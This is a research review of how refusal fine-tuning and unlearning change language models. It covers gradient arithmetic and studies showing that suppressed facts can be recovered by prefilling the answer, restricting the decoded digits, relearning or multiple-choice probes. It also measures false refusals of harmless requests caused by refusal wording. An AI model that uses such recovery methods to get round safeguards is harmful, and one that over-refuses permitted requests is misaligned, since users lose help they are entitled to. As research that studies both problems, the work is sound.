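# How the choice of refusal text shapes what safety fine-tuning changes in a language model

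## Refusal training and the question of what it changes

Refusal training is further training that makes a language model decline certain requests. Developers use it to keep chatbots from helping with crimes and to keep models from giving out private, copyrighted or dangerous information absorbed from their training text. Developers usually collect requests that the model should decline, pair each one with a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" or "I don't know", and train the model to produce that refusal. Models do learn to refuse this way, but it is much less clear whether the training changes the knowledge stored in the model or mostly teaches it a new output and leaves that knowledge in place. It is also unclear how much this depends on the refusal text that developers choose.

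### Tokens, logits and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v | x) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here x is the text so far, z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

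As a harmless example, suppose a model has memorized the record of Angelina Miller, born in 1989, and someone asks for her year of birth. Miller is an invented person from a set of fake personal records that Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, built to study forgetting. The memorized answer begins with her name, so the token "Angelina" has a high logit at the first step, say 5, against 2 for "I" and 1 for "The". If these were the only tokens, softmax would give "Angelina" a probability of about 94% and "I" about 5%.

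Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given responses to given prompts. For a prompt x and a desired response y, it adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the response's t-th token and y_<t is everything in the response before it. Let the desired response be "I don't know", and suppose that training lifts the logit of "I" from 2 to 8 and touches nothing else. Now "I" has a probability of about 95% and "Angelina" about 5%. The old answer has vanished from the output with its own logit unchanged, simply because probabilities must add up to one. The numbers are made up and real training moves many logits at once, but the arithmetic already shows why a refusal is weak evidence of forgetting.

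The refusal target is the text that fine-tuning trains a model to produce when it should decline a request. Some developers use a fixed refusal string, identical in every example. Others write longer targets, which *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides into a formulaic refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains why. A model trained only on refusals might refuse everything, so developers usually add harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) writes the combined objective as α times the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, plus (1 − α) times the loss on harmless requests paired with answers.

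### Declining to help and claiming not to know

In safety refusal, one of two uses of refusal text, the model should decline requests whose answers would do harm, but it doesn't need to lose the underlying knowledge. A model needs information about what poisons do to teach toxicology, and the developer only wants it to withhold that information from a would-be poisoner.

Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. If Angelina Miller asks a company to delete her record, retraining the whole model without it would cost far too much, so the developer uses two small sets of examples: a forget set, which the model should no longer answer, and a retain set, on which its behavior should stay the same. SFT on "I don't know" for the forget set is called rejection tuning. Other methods, mainly gradient ascent and a gentler variant called negative preference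 optimization (NPO), use no replacement text and instead lower the probability of the old answer.

Unlearning has a much stricter standard of success than safety training. Hu and colleagues define the goal as a model that behaves as if its training had never included the forget set. A model that answers "I don't know" but could still produce 1989 fails that standard. In safety training, a model that refuses a request it could still answer may be what the developer wanted, as long as nobody finds a way around the refusal.

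Using "I don't know" as the refusal text is also odd because rejection tuning attaches it to questions that the model answers correctly. R-tuning uses the same words truthfully. As *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it, developers find the questions that a model gets wrong and attach "I don't know" to those. The model can then use any internal signs of uncertainty to decide when to refuse. Those signs are absent in rejection tuning, so the model has to learn to refuse based on something else, and the name "Angelina Miller" is the obvious candidate.

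Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal on 213 matched sets of prompts. In six models, the shift in internal activations between a refused prompt and its answerable twin pointed in a similar direction for both kinds, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean identical directions). Features specific to each kind appeared mainly in the upper layers. This similarity is a limited reason to study knowledge and safety refusals together, because the knowledge refusals concerned fictional or unsupported things that a model could not know about, rather than facts it had learned and then been trained to disclaim.

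### Three depths of change

After rejection tuning, a model that answers "I don't know" when asked for Angelina Miller's year of birth may still be able to compute 1989. The tuning may have changed only the words it produces, by teaching it a new way to begin its answer. Hu and colleagues tested for this by giving fine-tuned models the question together with the beginning of the old answer, "Angelina Miller's year of birth is", and then taking the most probable digits among those that could form a year between 1975 and 2005. They scored errors from 0 (the right year) to 1 (twenty or more years off, or no year at all). Under ordinary questioning, the rejection-tuned model scored 0.82, which looks like thorough forgetting. With the answer started and the digits restricted, the score fell to 0.03, an average error of little more than half a year. Blind guessing would score about 0.5. In the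 same experiment, the model recovered nine-digit insurance numbers less completely, with the error falling from 0.53 to 0.33.

Training may also have changed how the model gets from the question to the fact. Researchers often describe a transformer's feed-forward blocks (MLPs) as a kind of memory. Each block holds value vectors, which carry the content, and computes a coefficient for each vector that sets how strongly it contributes to the result. The link to 1989 could then remain intact in the value vectors, even if the relevant ones no longer get any weight when the model is asked the question. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) makes a related distinction between the parts of a network that look up a fact and the parts that extract it for output.

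In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Zou and colleagues tried to find out which of these parts unlearning had altered. They made two models each unlearn ten well-known concepts, then restored pieces of the original model a few layers at a time. Restoring the value vectors closed less than 0.1% of the gap between the unlearned model's logits and the original's, while restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers closed 80% or more. So the value vectors in those layers were still usable after unlearning, and unlearning had changed how the model used them. However, the restored coefficients came from the original model and already carried the outcome of its lookup, so the 80% figure does not show that the unlearned model could have recovered the concepts without them.

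*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines which keywords in a prompt models rely on after unlearning by methods other than rejection tuning. On questions about news stories, the unlearned models relied on the same keywords as before in 70% of the cases where they still answered correctly, but in only 35% of the cases where they no longer did. Adding an instruction to focus on those keywords restored much of the missing knowledge without changing the weights.

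The deepest possible change is erasure, in which the weights no longer contain the link between Angelina Miller and 1989. If the knowledge is present but not expressed, it is suppressed, whether the change lies in the output or in the route. Erasure is hard to establish because a failed attempt to recover the fact may only mean that the attempt was a poor one. Training can also add machinery instead of removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to block the display of a fact but leave the fact intact.

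### The shortcut hypothesis and its rival

According to the shortcut hypothesis, refusal training mostly teaches a shortcut from surface features of a prompt to a stock response, and leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place. The argument is that a fixed refusal string is the same for every request, so its content teaches the model nothing about the subject. The model can learn only when to produce the string, and it can use any feature that separates the refused training prompts from the answered ones. Kim and Kim schematically treat a prompt as the sum of two signals, its meaning and its surface wording. Harmful training prompts carry both, and a formulaic refusal can become tied to either.

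Some of the best evidence for this comes from Xue and colleagues, who rewrote harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them, but a model that has seen only refusals might refuse anything. A run that gave refusals a weight of only 0.2 and ordinary answers the rest provides stronger evidence. The model still refused 71% of the rewrites, and the rate fell to 45% as further rewording made them less like the originals, so refusal tracked resemblance to the training prompts even though the harm was gone.

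A short opening can also make a model refuse without any safety training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), starting the response with "I'm sorry" led the base model Olmo-3-7B to refuse both unsafe requests and safe ones, such as a question about stopping a Python process. If a model already learns how to write refusals during pretraining, fine-tuning may need to do little more than make the opening words likely.

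The rival hypothesis is that training on a refusal changes how the model represents requests, so that it treats some as a distinct kind well before it produces a word. An early version appears in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), which found that safety fine-tuning added a transformation to the weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs. More recently, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training and counted refusals on 30 harmful prompts. In one pair of models, copying all the MLP weights produced 27 refusals, but copying the last five layers produced only 7. In the other pair, the counts were 17 and 0. The most effective single stretch of MLP weights was in layers 8 to 11, far from the output. These results are evidence against the view that refusal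 training makes only a superficial change to the last layers. They aren't decisive, since transplanted late layers may fail because they receive unfamiliar input from the layers below.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, add that different training methods change a model's internals in different ways. They trained three base models to refuse, using SFT, SFT with written-out reasoning and a preference method. Each method changed the model's refusal direction, the internal direction most closely tied to refusing, so that it differed from the base model's direction and from those the other methods produced.

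The two hypotheses differ on how the model recognizes a request it should refuse, but under either one, the model could keep its knowledge of Angelina Miller's birth year intact. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Du and colleagues (2025) that post-training changed the refusal direction but preserved the representations of knowledge. Evidence of deep reorganization therefore does not yet show that training erased the knowledge.

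### Telling the possibilities apart

Three kinds of test recur in this literature. A jailbreak is a prompt or manipulated context that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A probe tests for knowledge or features in the model's internal activations or answer probabilities instead of its free text. Relearning is brief further training, often on unrelated or partial data, to see whether suppressed knowledge returns. The table lists the expected result of each test in the case of Angelina Miller.

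| Test | Output shortcut | Reorganized request | Erased fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Rewording the question, or supplying the start of the answer, often yields 1989 | Rewording helps less, because the model recognizes the request in other forms | No prompt yields 1989 beyond chance |
| Probe | 1989 stands out among possible years; the request looks much as it did before training | 1989 may still stand out, but refused requests form a distinct group inside the network | 1989 looks like any other year |
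| Relearning | 1989 returns quickly, even after unrelated training | 1989 can return, perhaps with more training or closer data | 1989 returns no sooner than in a model that never saw it |

Each of these tests has confounds. Multiple-choice questions are a popular probe because they leave little room for a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same hazardous questions with and without answer options. With options, the models were about as accurate on the questions they tended to refuse in open form as on the others. This fits suppression well, but it also means that a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether a model would refuse in conversation.

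A rise in such a score can mislead in the other direction. In the LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an intervention on two unlearned models turned some wrong answers right, but only 40 to 47% of those answers came with reasoning that supported the correct choice. Relearning tests also need a control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. If harmless further training brings 1989 back in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, the unlearned model had kept the fact.

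Refusal and forgetting can also depend on different parts of a single training method. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, combined a component that targets the model's knowledge with one that targets its response. When the knowledge component was removed, the model still refused strongly but forgot less on multiple-choice questions. Its refusals deteriorated badly when the response component was removed instead.

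### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence rests on a handful of shared test sets.

- TOFU contains questions and answers about invented authors, so that researchers control exactly what a model has learned about them before it unlearns anything.
- RWKU tests unlearning on real, well-known people, whom models have already met in pretraining.
- WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity.
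- AdvBench is a collection of harmful instructions that a safe model should refuse.
- XSTest pairs 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones with 200 unsafe prompts, and so measures false refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.
- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, from high school biology to law, and shows whether training has damaged what the model should have kept.

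## How training on a fixed refusal moves the model's probabilities

For a forget set of N questions and a refusal r, rejection tuning minimizes the supervised fine-tuning loss

L_RT = −(1/N) Σ_x Σ_t log p(r_t | x, r_<t)

where x runs over the questions and r_t is the t-th token of the refusal. The old answer appears nowhere in this formula.

Many researchers use more than one refusal. *RWKU* (2024) took 100 refusal templates from TOFU, and *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same templates for its rejection-tuning baseline. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) draws each preferred response from a pool of 100 refusals to keep the model from overfitting to a single pattern. A fixed refusal string is the simplest case, and the training update at each token works the same way for any target text.

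### The gradient at one token

Write q_i for the model's probability of token i and k for the token that training wants next. The loss at this position is the cross-entropy −log q_k. Substituting the softmax formula gives

−log q_k = −z_k + log Σ_u exp(z_u)

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_i is exp(z_i) / Σ_u exp(z_u), which is q_i. So the gradient is q_k − 1 for the target token and q_i for every other token. Training moves against the gradient, so with a step size of 1, the target's logit rises by 1 − q_k and every other token's logit falls by that token's probability.

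Adding up the absolute values gives the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, a measure of its total size:

(1 − q_k) + Σ_{i≠k} q_i = 2(1 − q_k)

This is close to its maximum of 2 when the model assigns the target a very low probability, and it falls to 0 as that probability approaches 1. An unlikely refusal string therefore produces the largest initial updates.

### A three-token example

Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens when someone asks for the capital of France: "Paris" with probability 0.90, "Lyon" with 0.09 and a refusal token with 0.01. Training on the refusal by updating the logits directly, with a step size of 1, changes these probabilities as follows:

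| Steps taken | "Paris" | "Lyon" | Refusal | "Paris" relative to "Lyon" | Size of next gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 to 1 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 4.4 to 1 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.4 to 1 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.8 to 1 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.45 |

In the earlier example of Angelina Miller, the refusal became more probable than the old answer, "Paris", while the logit for "Paris" stayed the same. But cross-entropy does lower that logit, by 0.90 in the first step. Each decrease equals the current probability of "Paris", so the decreases shrink as the refusal becomes more probable, to 0.13 by the sixth step.

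"Paris" also stays ahead of "Lyon", however long training goes on. Each step narrows the gap between their logits by the difference between their probabilities, which is always less than half the gap, so no step can close it. The lead shrinks from ten to one to about three to two. If the refusal were ruled out, the model would still favor the right city.

Real models show much the same pattern when they are tested without the option to refuse. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* removed the knowledge component from its training method and found that, when the model could not decline, it picked the correct one of four options 50% of the time. Chance is 25%, and the full method scored 15.8%. The method used varied refusals, so this isn't a test of a fixed string, but the model plainly still ranked the old answer above the alternatives.

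The example can also show what an unfamiliar refusal might do. "Paris" still starts ten times as likely as "Lyon", and only the refusal's initial probability changes. If the refusal starts at 0.30, it reaches 0.75 in two steps, and "Paris" is still more than four times as likely as "Lyon". If it starts at 0.0001, it takes eight steps to reach 0.77, and by then "Paris" is at 0.120 and "Lyon" at 0.114. The individual steps are hardly larger than before, since the gradient was already near its maximum at a refusal probability of 0.01. But it takes more of them for the refusal to become the most likely response, and training keeps lowering the probability of "Paris" throughout. On this arithmetic, a strange enough refusal would almost eliminate the model's preference for the right answer.

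### What the example leaves out

Real training can't adjust the logits of one question on their own. It adjusts weights that every prompt shares. In the simplest case, only the last layer changes. That layer multiplies a matrix W by a vector h, the network's internal summary of the text so far, to get the logits. After one training step of size η on a prompt with summary h, the logit of token i on some other prompt, with summary h′, changes by

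Δz_i(h′) = −η (q_i − 1[i = k]) (h · h′)

where 1[i = k] is 1 for the target token and 0 otherwise. If the two summaries point in similar directions, the refusal token becomes more likely on the other prompt too, whether or not anyone wanted that.

In a forget set with many questions, a fixed refusal string begins with the same token every time, while the old answers differ. If the summaries of a hundred questions share a common direction, a single pass raises the refusal token a hundred times along that direction but lowers "Paris" mainly on the one question about France. The refusal token can then become the most likely first token on every question after each old answer has been pushed down much less than the three-token example suggests. So the near-flattening produced by a very unfamiliar refusal may not carry over to a real forget set. The same calculation gives one reason to expect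 a shortcut, because training ties the refusal token most strongly to whatever the forget questions share.

The example leaves out several other details. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so the probability taken from "Paris" could go to many different ones. Developers usually add a retain set, whose gradients counteract changes elsewhere. Training also changes the earlier layers, and the loss doesn't determine whether this alters how the model looks up the fact or only how it starts its reply.

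### Why the first token matters most

A refusal usually has several tokens, and during training the model predicts each one from the correct earlier ones. For example, the three words of "I don't know" might start with probabilities of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.80 (invented numbers, with each word treated as one token), which give gradients of size 1.98, 1.40 and 0.40. After some training, the probabilities might be 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99, with gradients of 0.80, 0.02 and 0.02, so almost all the remaining gradient comes from "I".

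A fixed refusal always continues the same way, so once the model has seen "I don't", it can predict "know" without using the question. After enough repetitions, it does so with near certainty. The model needs only the first token to distinguish questions it should refuse from those it should answer, so it soon learns very little from the later tokens.

Rejection tuning trains the model on the question followed by "I", then by "I don't", but never on the question followed by the start of the old answer, "Angelina Miller's year of birth is". The model's predictions after those words can change only as a side effect of shared weights. This would explain why Hu and colleagues recovered the year almost perfectly when they supplied those words and allowed only plausible digits. Supplying the words skipped the token that training had changed most, and restricting the digits meant that 1989 was compared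 only with other plausible years.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, changed the training data to cover those neglected positions. Their method, JensUn++, takes a random number of tokens from the start of the old answer and appends the refusal to them. At each position in that fragment, the target is the first token of the refusal, so the model learns to switch to the refusal from wherever it is in the answer. The method also gives half of the loss weight to the first token, on the grounds that a model that gets it wrong never reaches the later tokens on its own.

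### A loss that starts gently

JensUn++ extends a method called JensUn, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*. JensUn keeps the fixed refusal string and replaces the cross-entropy loss. Its target is "No idea", repeated and then cut to the length of the old answer, so an answer of four tokens gets "No idea No idea" if each word is one token. At each position, the loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's distribution Q and a distribution P that puts all its probability on the target token:

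JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i). When P puts all its probability on one token k, KL(P ‖ Q) reduces to −log q_k, the cross-entropy loss used in rejection tuning. That loss grows without limit as q_k approaches zero, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most log 2. On the retain set, JensUn minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the current model and the reference model, which preserves the original model's behavior without teaching it new answers.

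Singh and colleagues prove that the ℓ1 norm of the forget gradient at one token is

q_k (1 − q_k) log((1 + q_k) / q_k)

Compared with cross-entropy, there is an extra factor of q_k, which dominates when the refusal is unlikely. At q_k = 0.01, the norm is about 0.046, while the norm for cross-entropy is 1.98, more than forty times as large. The norm with the extra factor peaks at about 0.31 when q_k is near 0.32, then falls back to zero as the refusal becomes certain.

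Singh and colleagues argue that starting with a small forget gradient protects the rest of the model. Before the first update, the model is identical to the reference model, so the retain loss has zero gradient and cannot counteract the forget loss. The forget gradient is largest at this point with cross-entropy, but starts near zero with the Jensen-Shannon loss, so the forget and retain gradients can grow together.

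Their derivation also implies that, at any single token, the Jensen-Shannon gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by ½ q_k log((1 + q_k) / q_k). It therefore raises the refusal and lowers the other tokens in the same proportions as cross-entropy. In small steps, it would move "Paris" and "Lyon" along the same path, but more slowly. Any advantage of JensUn must therefore come from how it weights different tokens and prompts, and from the balance with the retain loss.

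The main experiment used Less Prominent Facts, a dataset of questions about five historical events such as the Challenger disaster, with 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain. The researchers asked each forget question in 15 paraphrases, with and without other questions and answers placed before it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every attempt. They also had another language model compare the unlearned model's replies to everyday instructions with the original model's replies, where a win rate of 0.50 means equal quality. One baseline had the same "No idea" target but used KL divergence in place of both Jensen-Shannon terms.

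| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Worst-case forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| KL loss, "No idea" | 1% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn, "No idea" | 0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

Both losses removed the answers from the output, but the KL loss did more damage to the model's other responses. Its win rate dropped early in training and never recovered, as the gradient argument predicts. When asked for a snarky summary of *The Shining*, the KL model began "No, not that The Shining, the other one." This is only one sample, but the first token of "No idea" seems to have spread to an unrelated prompt. The removal was also less durable with the KL loss. Brief training on unrelated facts brought worst-case accuracy back to 40%, compared with only 3% after JensUn.

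This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the loss, but the researchers tuned the methods separately and settled on a learning rate for JensUn about three times that of the KL baseline. They also trained with AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny initial gradient does not necessarily produce a tiny initial step. The relative size of the forget and retain gradients matters more, and the evidence about it is mixed. Singh and colleagues show that the two stay close in size throughout training. Peleg and colleagues, from the same group, write that the forget gradient still dominates early under a Jensen-Shannon loss and vanishes later. They rescale the forget loss during training by the ratio of the two gradient norms.

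JensUn also has side effects early in training. In its training curves, retain accuracy fell over the first 50 steps and returned to its original level only around step 175. Forget accuracy had reached zero by step 100, so stopping then would have left retain accuracy below its original level.

Ordinary rejection tuning did much worse in a separate test on RWKU. On fill-in-the-blank questions, it lowered worst-case accuracy only from 91.0% to 89.1%, while JensUn lowered it to 16.3%. Because rejection tuning barely changed the model's output here, the test reveals little about what lies beneath that output. Cross-entropy itself may not be the cause of the poor result, since it suppressed nearly every answer in the other experiment. Singh and colleagues kept the benchmark's default settings for rejection tuning but tuned most of its competitors, and the training text also differed.

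When Peleg and colleagues used JensUn to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn four topics in turn, 77% of the replies to forget questions were gibberish. Asked about Britney Spears, one model began "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani" and kept repeating the phrase. It had apparently learned to start with "No", but then continued with the name of a band. The truncated target probably contributes to this, because many answers in these datasets are only a word or two long, so the model gets little practice in finishing the refusal and stopping. JensUn++ instead uses a complete sentence taken from the model's own replies to questions about things that don't exist, such as "I am unable to verify this information." It produced no gibberish in the same test, and worst-case forget accuracy was 3%, against 14% for JensUn. But JensUn++ also changed the token weights, the training prefixes and the balance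 of losses, so the improvement can't be attributed to the refusal text alone.

### Does the choice of string matter?

Singh and colleagues changed only the wording, replacing "No idea" with "Don't know that", and again reached 0% worst-case forget accuracy, with a win rate of 0.44. They conclude that the result is not specific to one refusal target. That is a fair conclusion about the output, and the slightly lower win rate could be noise because it is based on 100 prompts. But the two phrases are similar, since both are short and odd as replies from a polished assistant. And because forget accuracy was zero with both, the test can't show whether one phrase left more knowledge in the model than the other.

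No published experiment appears to have varied only the refusal string's familiarity and measured how much knowledge the model retained. The prediction from the three-token example, that a less familiar refusal would flatten the old ranking more, remains untested.

*ZeroUnlearn* (2026) redirects facts to a neutral target, and compared "I don't know.", "Hello." and an end-of-text marker as targets. "Hello." is surely a strange reply to a factual question, yet the three did about equally well. On one dataset, the main forgetting score (lower is better) was 1.00 ± 1.34 for "I don't know.", 0.20 ± 0.60 for "Hello." and 0.40 ± 0.80 for the marker, so the ranges overlap. The comparison did not measure how unlikely the model found each target, and models with similar forgetting scores can retain different amounts of recoverable knowledge.

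*R-TOFU* (2025) found larger differences in models that write out their reasoning. Targets whose reasoning ended in uncertainty scored 0.60 on average, against 0.48 for a flat refusal placed in the reasoning. Those targets differed in length and content as well as familiarity. Peleg and colleagues found that putting "Unfortunately," before their refusal lowered the rate at which knowledge survived, both before and after relearning. This comparison is the closest match because it changes little else and includes a recovery test. But it changes the crucial first token, and it isn't clear whether "Unfortunately," was more or less familiar to the model than the opening it replaced.

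Research on fine-tuning in general gives some indirect support to the idea that training on unfamiliar text changes a model more. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that a model can learn likely tokens with minimal change to its weights, while unlikely ones force updates that disrupt its earlier behavior. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that training text that was less predictable to the model tended to go with larger drops in performance on other tasks. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the destructive gradients to tokens where the model confidently predicts one thing and the training text has another. It calls these confident conflicts, and rejection tuning creates them on purpose.

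A refusal string that disrupts the model more might damage abilities that developers want to keep. It might weaken the link between France and Paris, or make the model worse at everything. The refusal training might also be easier to undo. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions, trained it further on chemistry text, and measured how well it still predicted 50,000 of its earlier training responses. The model forgot responses that had been familiar to the base model about four times less than unfamiliar ones that the instruction-trained model had learned equally well. If refusals behave the same way, an unfamiliar string would disrupt the old answer more during training, but the model would also forget that string sooner during later fine-tuning.

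## How the wording of refusals affects which requests are refused

A model that learns to refuse also has to learn which requests to refuse. A model that learned to recognize harm would refuse to help someone blow up a house but would still explain how to blow up a balloon, while one that relied on surface features, such as the words "blow up", would often refuse both. False refusals are therefore a fairly direct sign that a model relies on surface features, and researchers can count them without looking inside the model.

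The wording of the refusals in the training data strongly affects how often this happens. Most of the evidence comes from Kim and Kim, who changed the refusals but kept the requests the same.

### The same requests with different refusals

The researchers fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier instruction or safety training, each on 1,024 ordinary requests with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. Another language model first rewrote the refusals so that each opened with a refusal statement, followed by a rationale of at least two sentences. Safety data often have this form already. In a sample of 256 responses from the source dataset, 222 began with a refusal and then explained it.

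The rewriting model then produced the other versions. Some kept only the statement or only the rationale, and some moved the statement to the middle or the end. Two more made the rationale either specific to the request or generic. For a request about counterfeiting, the specific rationale began "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and the generic one began "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

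A model trained only on rationales can still decline requests, even though it never learns to say that it can't help. When asked how to blow up a house, Llama-3.1-8B trained this way replied that it was "highly illegal and dangerous" and suggested professional help for problems with the home. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it gave instructions. The same model refused both requests when it was trained on statements that it can't help, followed by rationales.

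The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with after each kind of training. OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless requests with risky-sounding words; MaliciousInstruct contains harmful requests.

| Refusals in training | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
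| Statement in the middle | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Statement at the end | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Statement only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rationale only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Generic rationale only | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Request-specific rationale only | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Removing the statement raised compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 0.39 to 0.71, and naming the requested act in the rationale raised it to 0.80. Removing the statement helped in all four models, and also in models ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. It had little effect on safety. Compliance with direct harmful requests rose by four percentage points on MaliciousInstruct and did not rise on AdvBench. On four benchmarks that include jailbreaks, the average rate of harmful compliance was 0.20 without the statement and 0.21 with it.

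Adding a rationale after a statement didn't help. Llama complied with fewer harmless requests than it did after training on statements alone, and so did two of the other three models on XSTest. A rationale seems to do little good if the first few tokens already commit the model to refusing, which would also explain why moving the statement to the middle or end helped so much.

When the safety data included 2,048 harmful examples instead of 256, XSTest compliance fell to 0.16 for statements alone and 0.35 for statements with rationales, but held at 0.70 for rationales alone. With this much data, adding a rationale after the statement reduced the drop in compliance but came far from eliminating it.

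The size of these gaps depends on what counts as a refusal. For harmless requests, Kim and Kim used a strict rule that counted any reply with an apology, disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if it went on to answer. For example, the rule counted a reply as a refusal when a model was asked how to shoot a goal in football, apologized for having no physical abilities and then gave tips. For Llama trained on rationales alone, XSTest compliance was 0.71 under the strict rule, 0.81 under a more lenient one and 0.74 according to human raters. The paper has no such comparison for models trained on refusal statements. Those models presumably apologize more, so the strict rule may exaggerate their false refusals.

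The absolute numbers also don't reliably indicate how commercial assistants behave. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the released version of the same base model, complied with 85% of XSTest requests and 7% of AdvBench requests, so a larger training process can avoid most of these false refusals. Some developers have also moved away from training models to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that o3 received refusal training, while GPT-5 Thinking received "safe-completion" training, which focuses on whether the output is safe.

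### Which property of the statement matters

Length doesn't seem to explain the difference. The rationales averaged 361 characters and the statements 89, but when Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, about 98 characters on average, Llama's XSTest compliance was 0.74, slightly higher than with full rationales.

Adding a fixed phrase to the training responses can lower compliance even when the phrase expresses no refusal or caution. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, with the rest of the training data unchanged, lowered compliance from 0.71 to 0.44, close to the 0.39 measured with refusal statements. When asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, one model trained with the phrase thanked the user, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The same model trained on rationales alone had suggested epoxy putty and explained how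 to apply it. The drop also can't be due to a judge that penalizes apologies, because the phrase isn't an apology.

The likely reason is that the phrase marks the safety examples. Rationales can begin in many ways, but when they share an opening, fine-tuning teaches the model to associate a single first token with whatever the harmful prompts have in common, as it does with a fixed refusal string. Once the model has written the opening, it continues with a warning, as it did in training.

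The meaning of the opening may still matter in some models. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 73% of OKTest requests after training with the neutral phrase, almost as many as with rationales alone (76%) and far more than with refusal statements (55%).

If a repeated opening makes models refuse harmless requests, varying it should reduce those refusals. Kim and Kim replaced the original refusals with fifteen written in different styles, including "Regrettably, I cannot assist with this type of request" and "That's not something I can provide guidance on". Compliance with harmless XSTest requests rose from 0.39 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Mistral, but only from 0.37 to 0.43 in Qwen, and it stayed at 0.44 in Gemma. Mistral's compliance with harmful AdvBench requests also rose, from 0.01 to 0.10. No model complied with as many harmless requests as it had with rationales alone.

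The original statements also varied in wording, because the rewriting instructions preserved existing text. One statement declined to help with "inappropriate or illegal activities", and another declined to give instructions on putting a fork in the microwave. They mainly shared a formulaic style, often opening with an apology. The experiment therefore compared formulaic statements with deliberately varied ones, and how much worse a word-for-word identical refusal would be is unknown. The neutral phrase was the only text that every safety example repeated exactly.

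### Tying refusals to a single word

The keyword experiment comes closest to deliberately creating a shortcut. Kim and Kim chose five words (*drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*) that often appear both in harmful requests and in harmless requests that resemble them. For each word, they trained a model on data that put a refusal statement before the rationale only when the harmful request contained that word, which was the case for about 51 of the 256. The other refusals consisted of a rationale alone. They then tested each model on 50 harmless requests per word.

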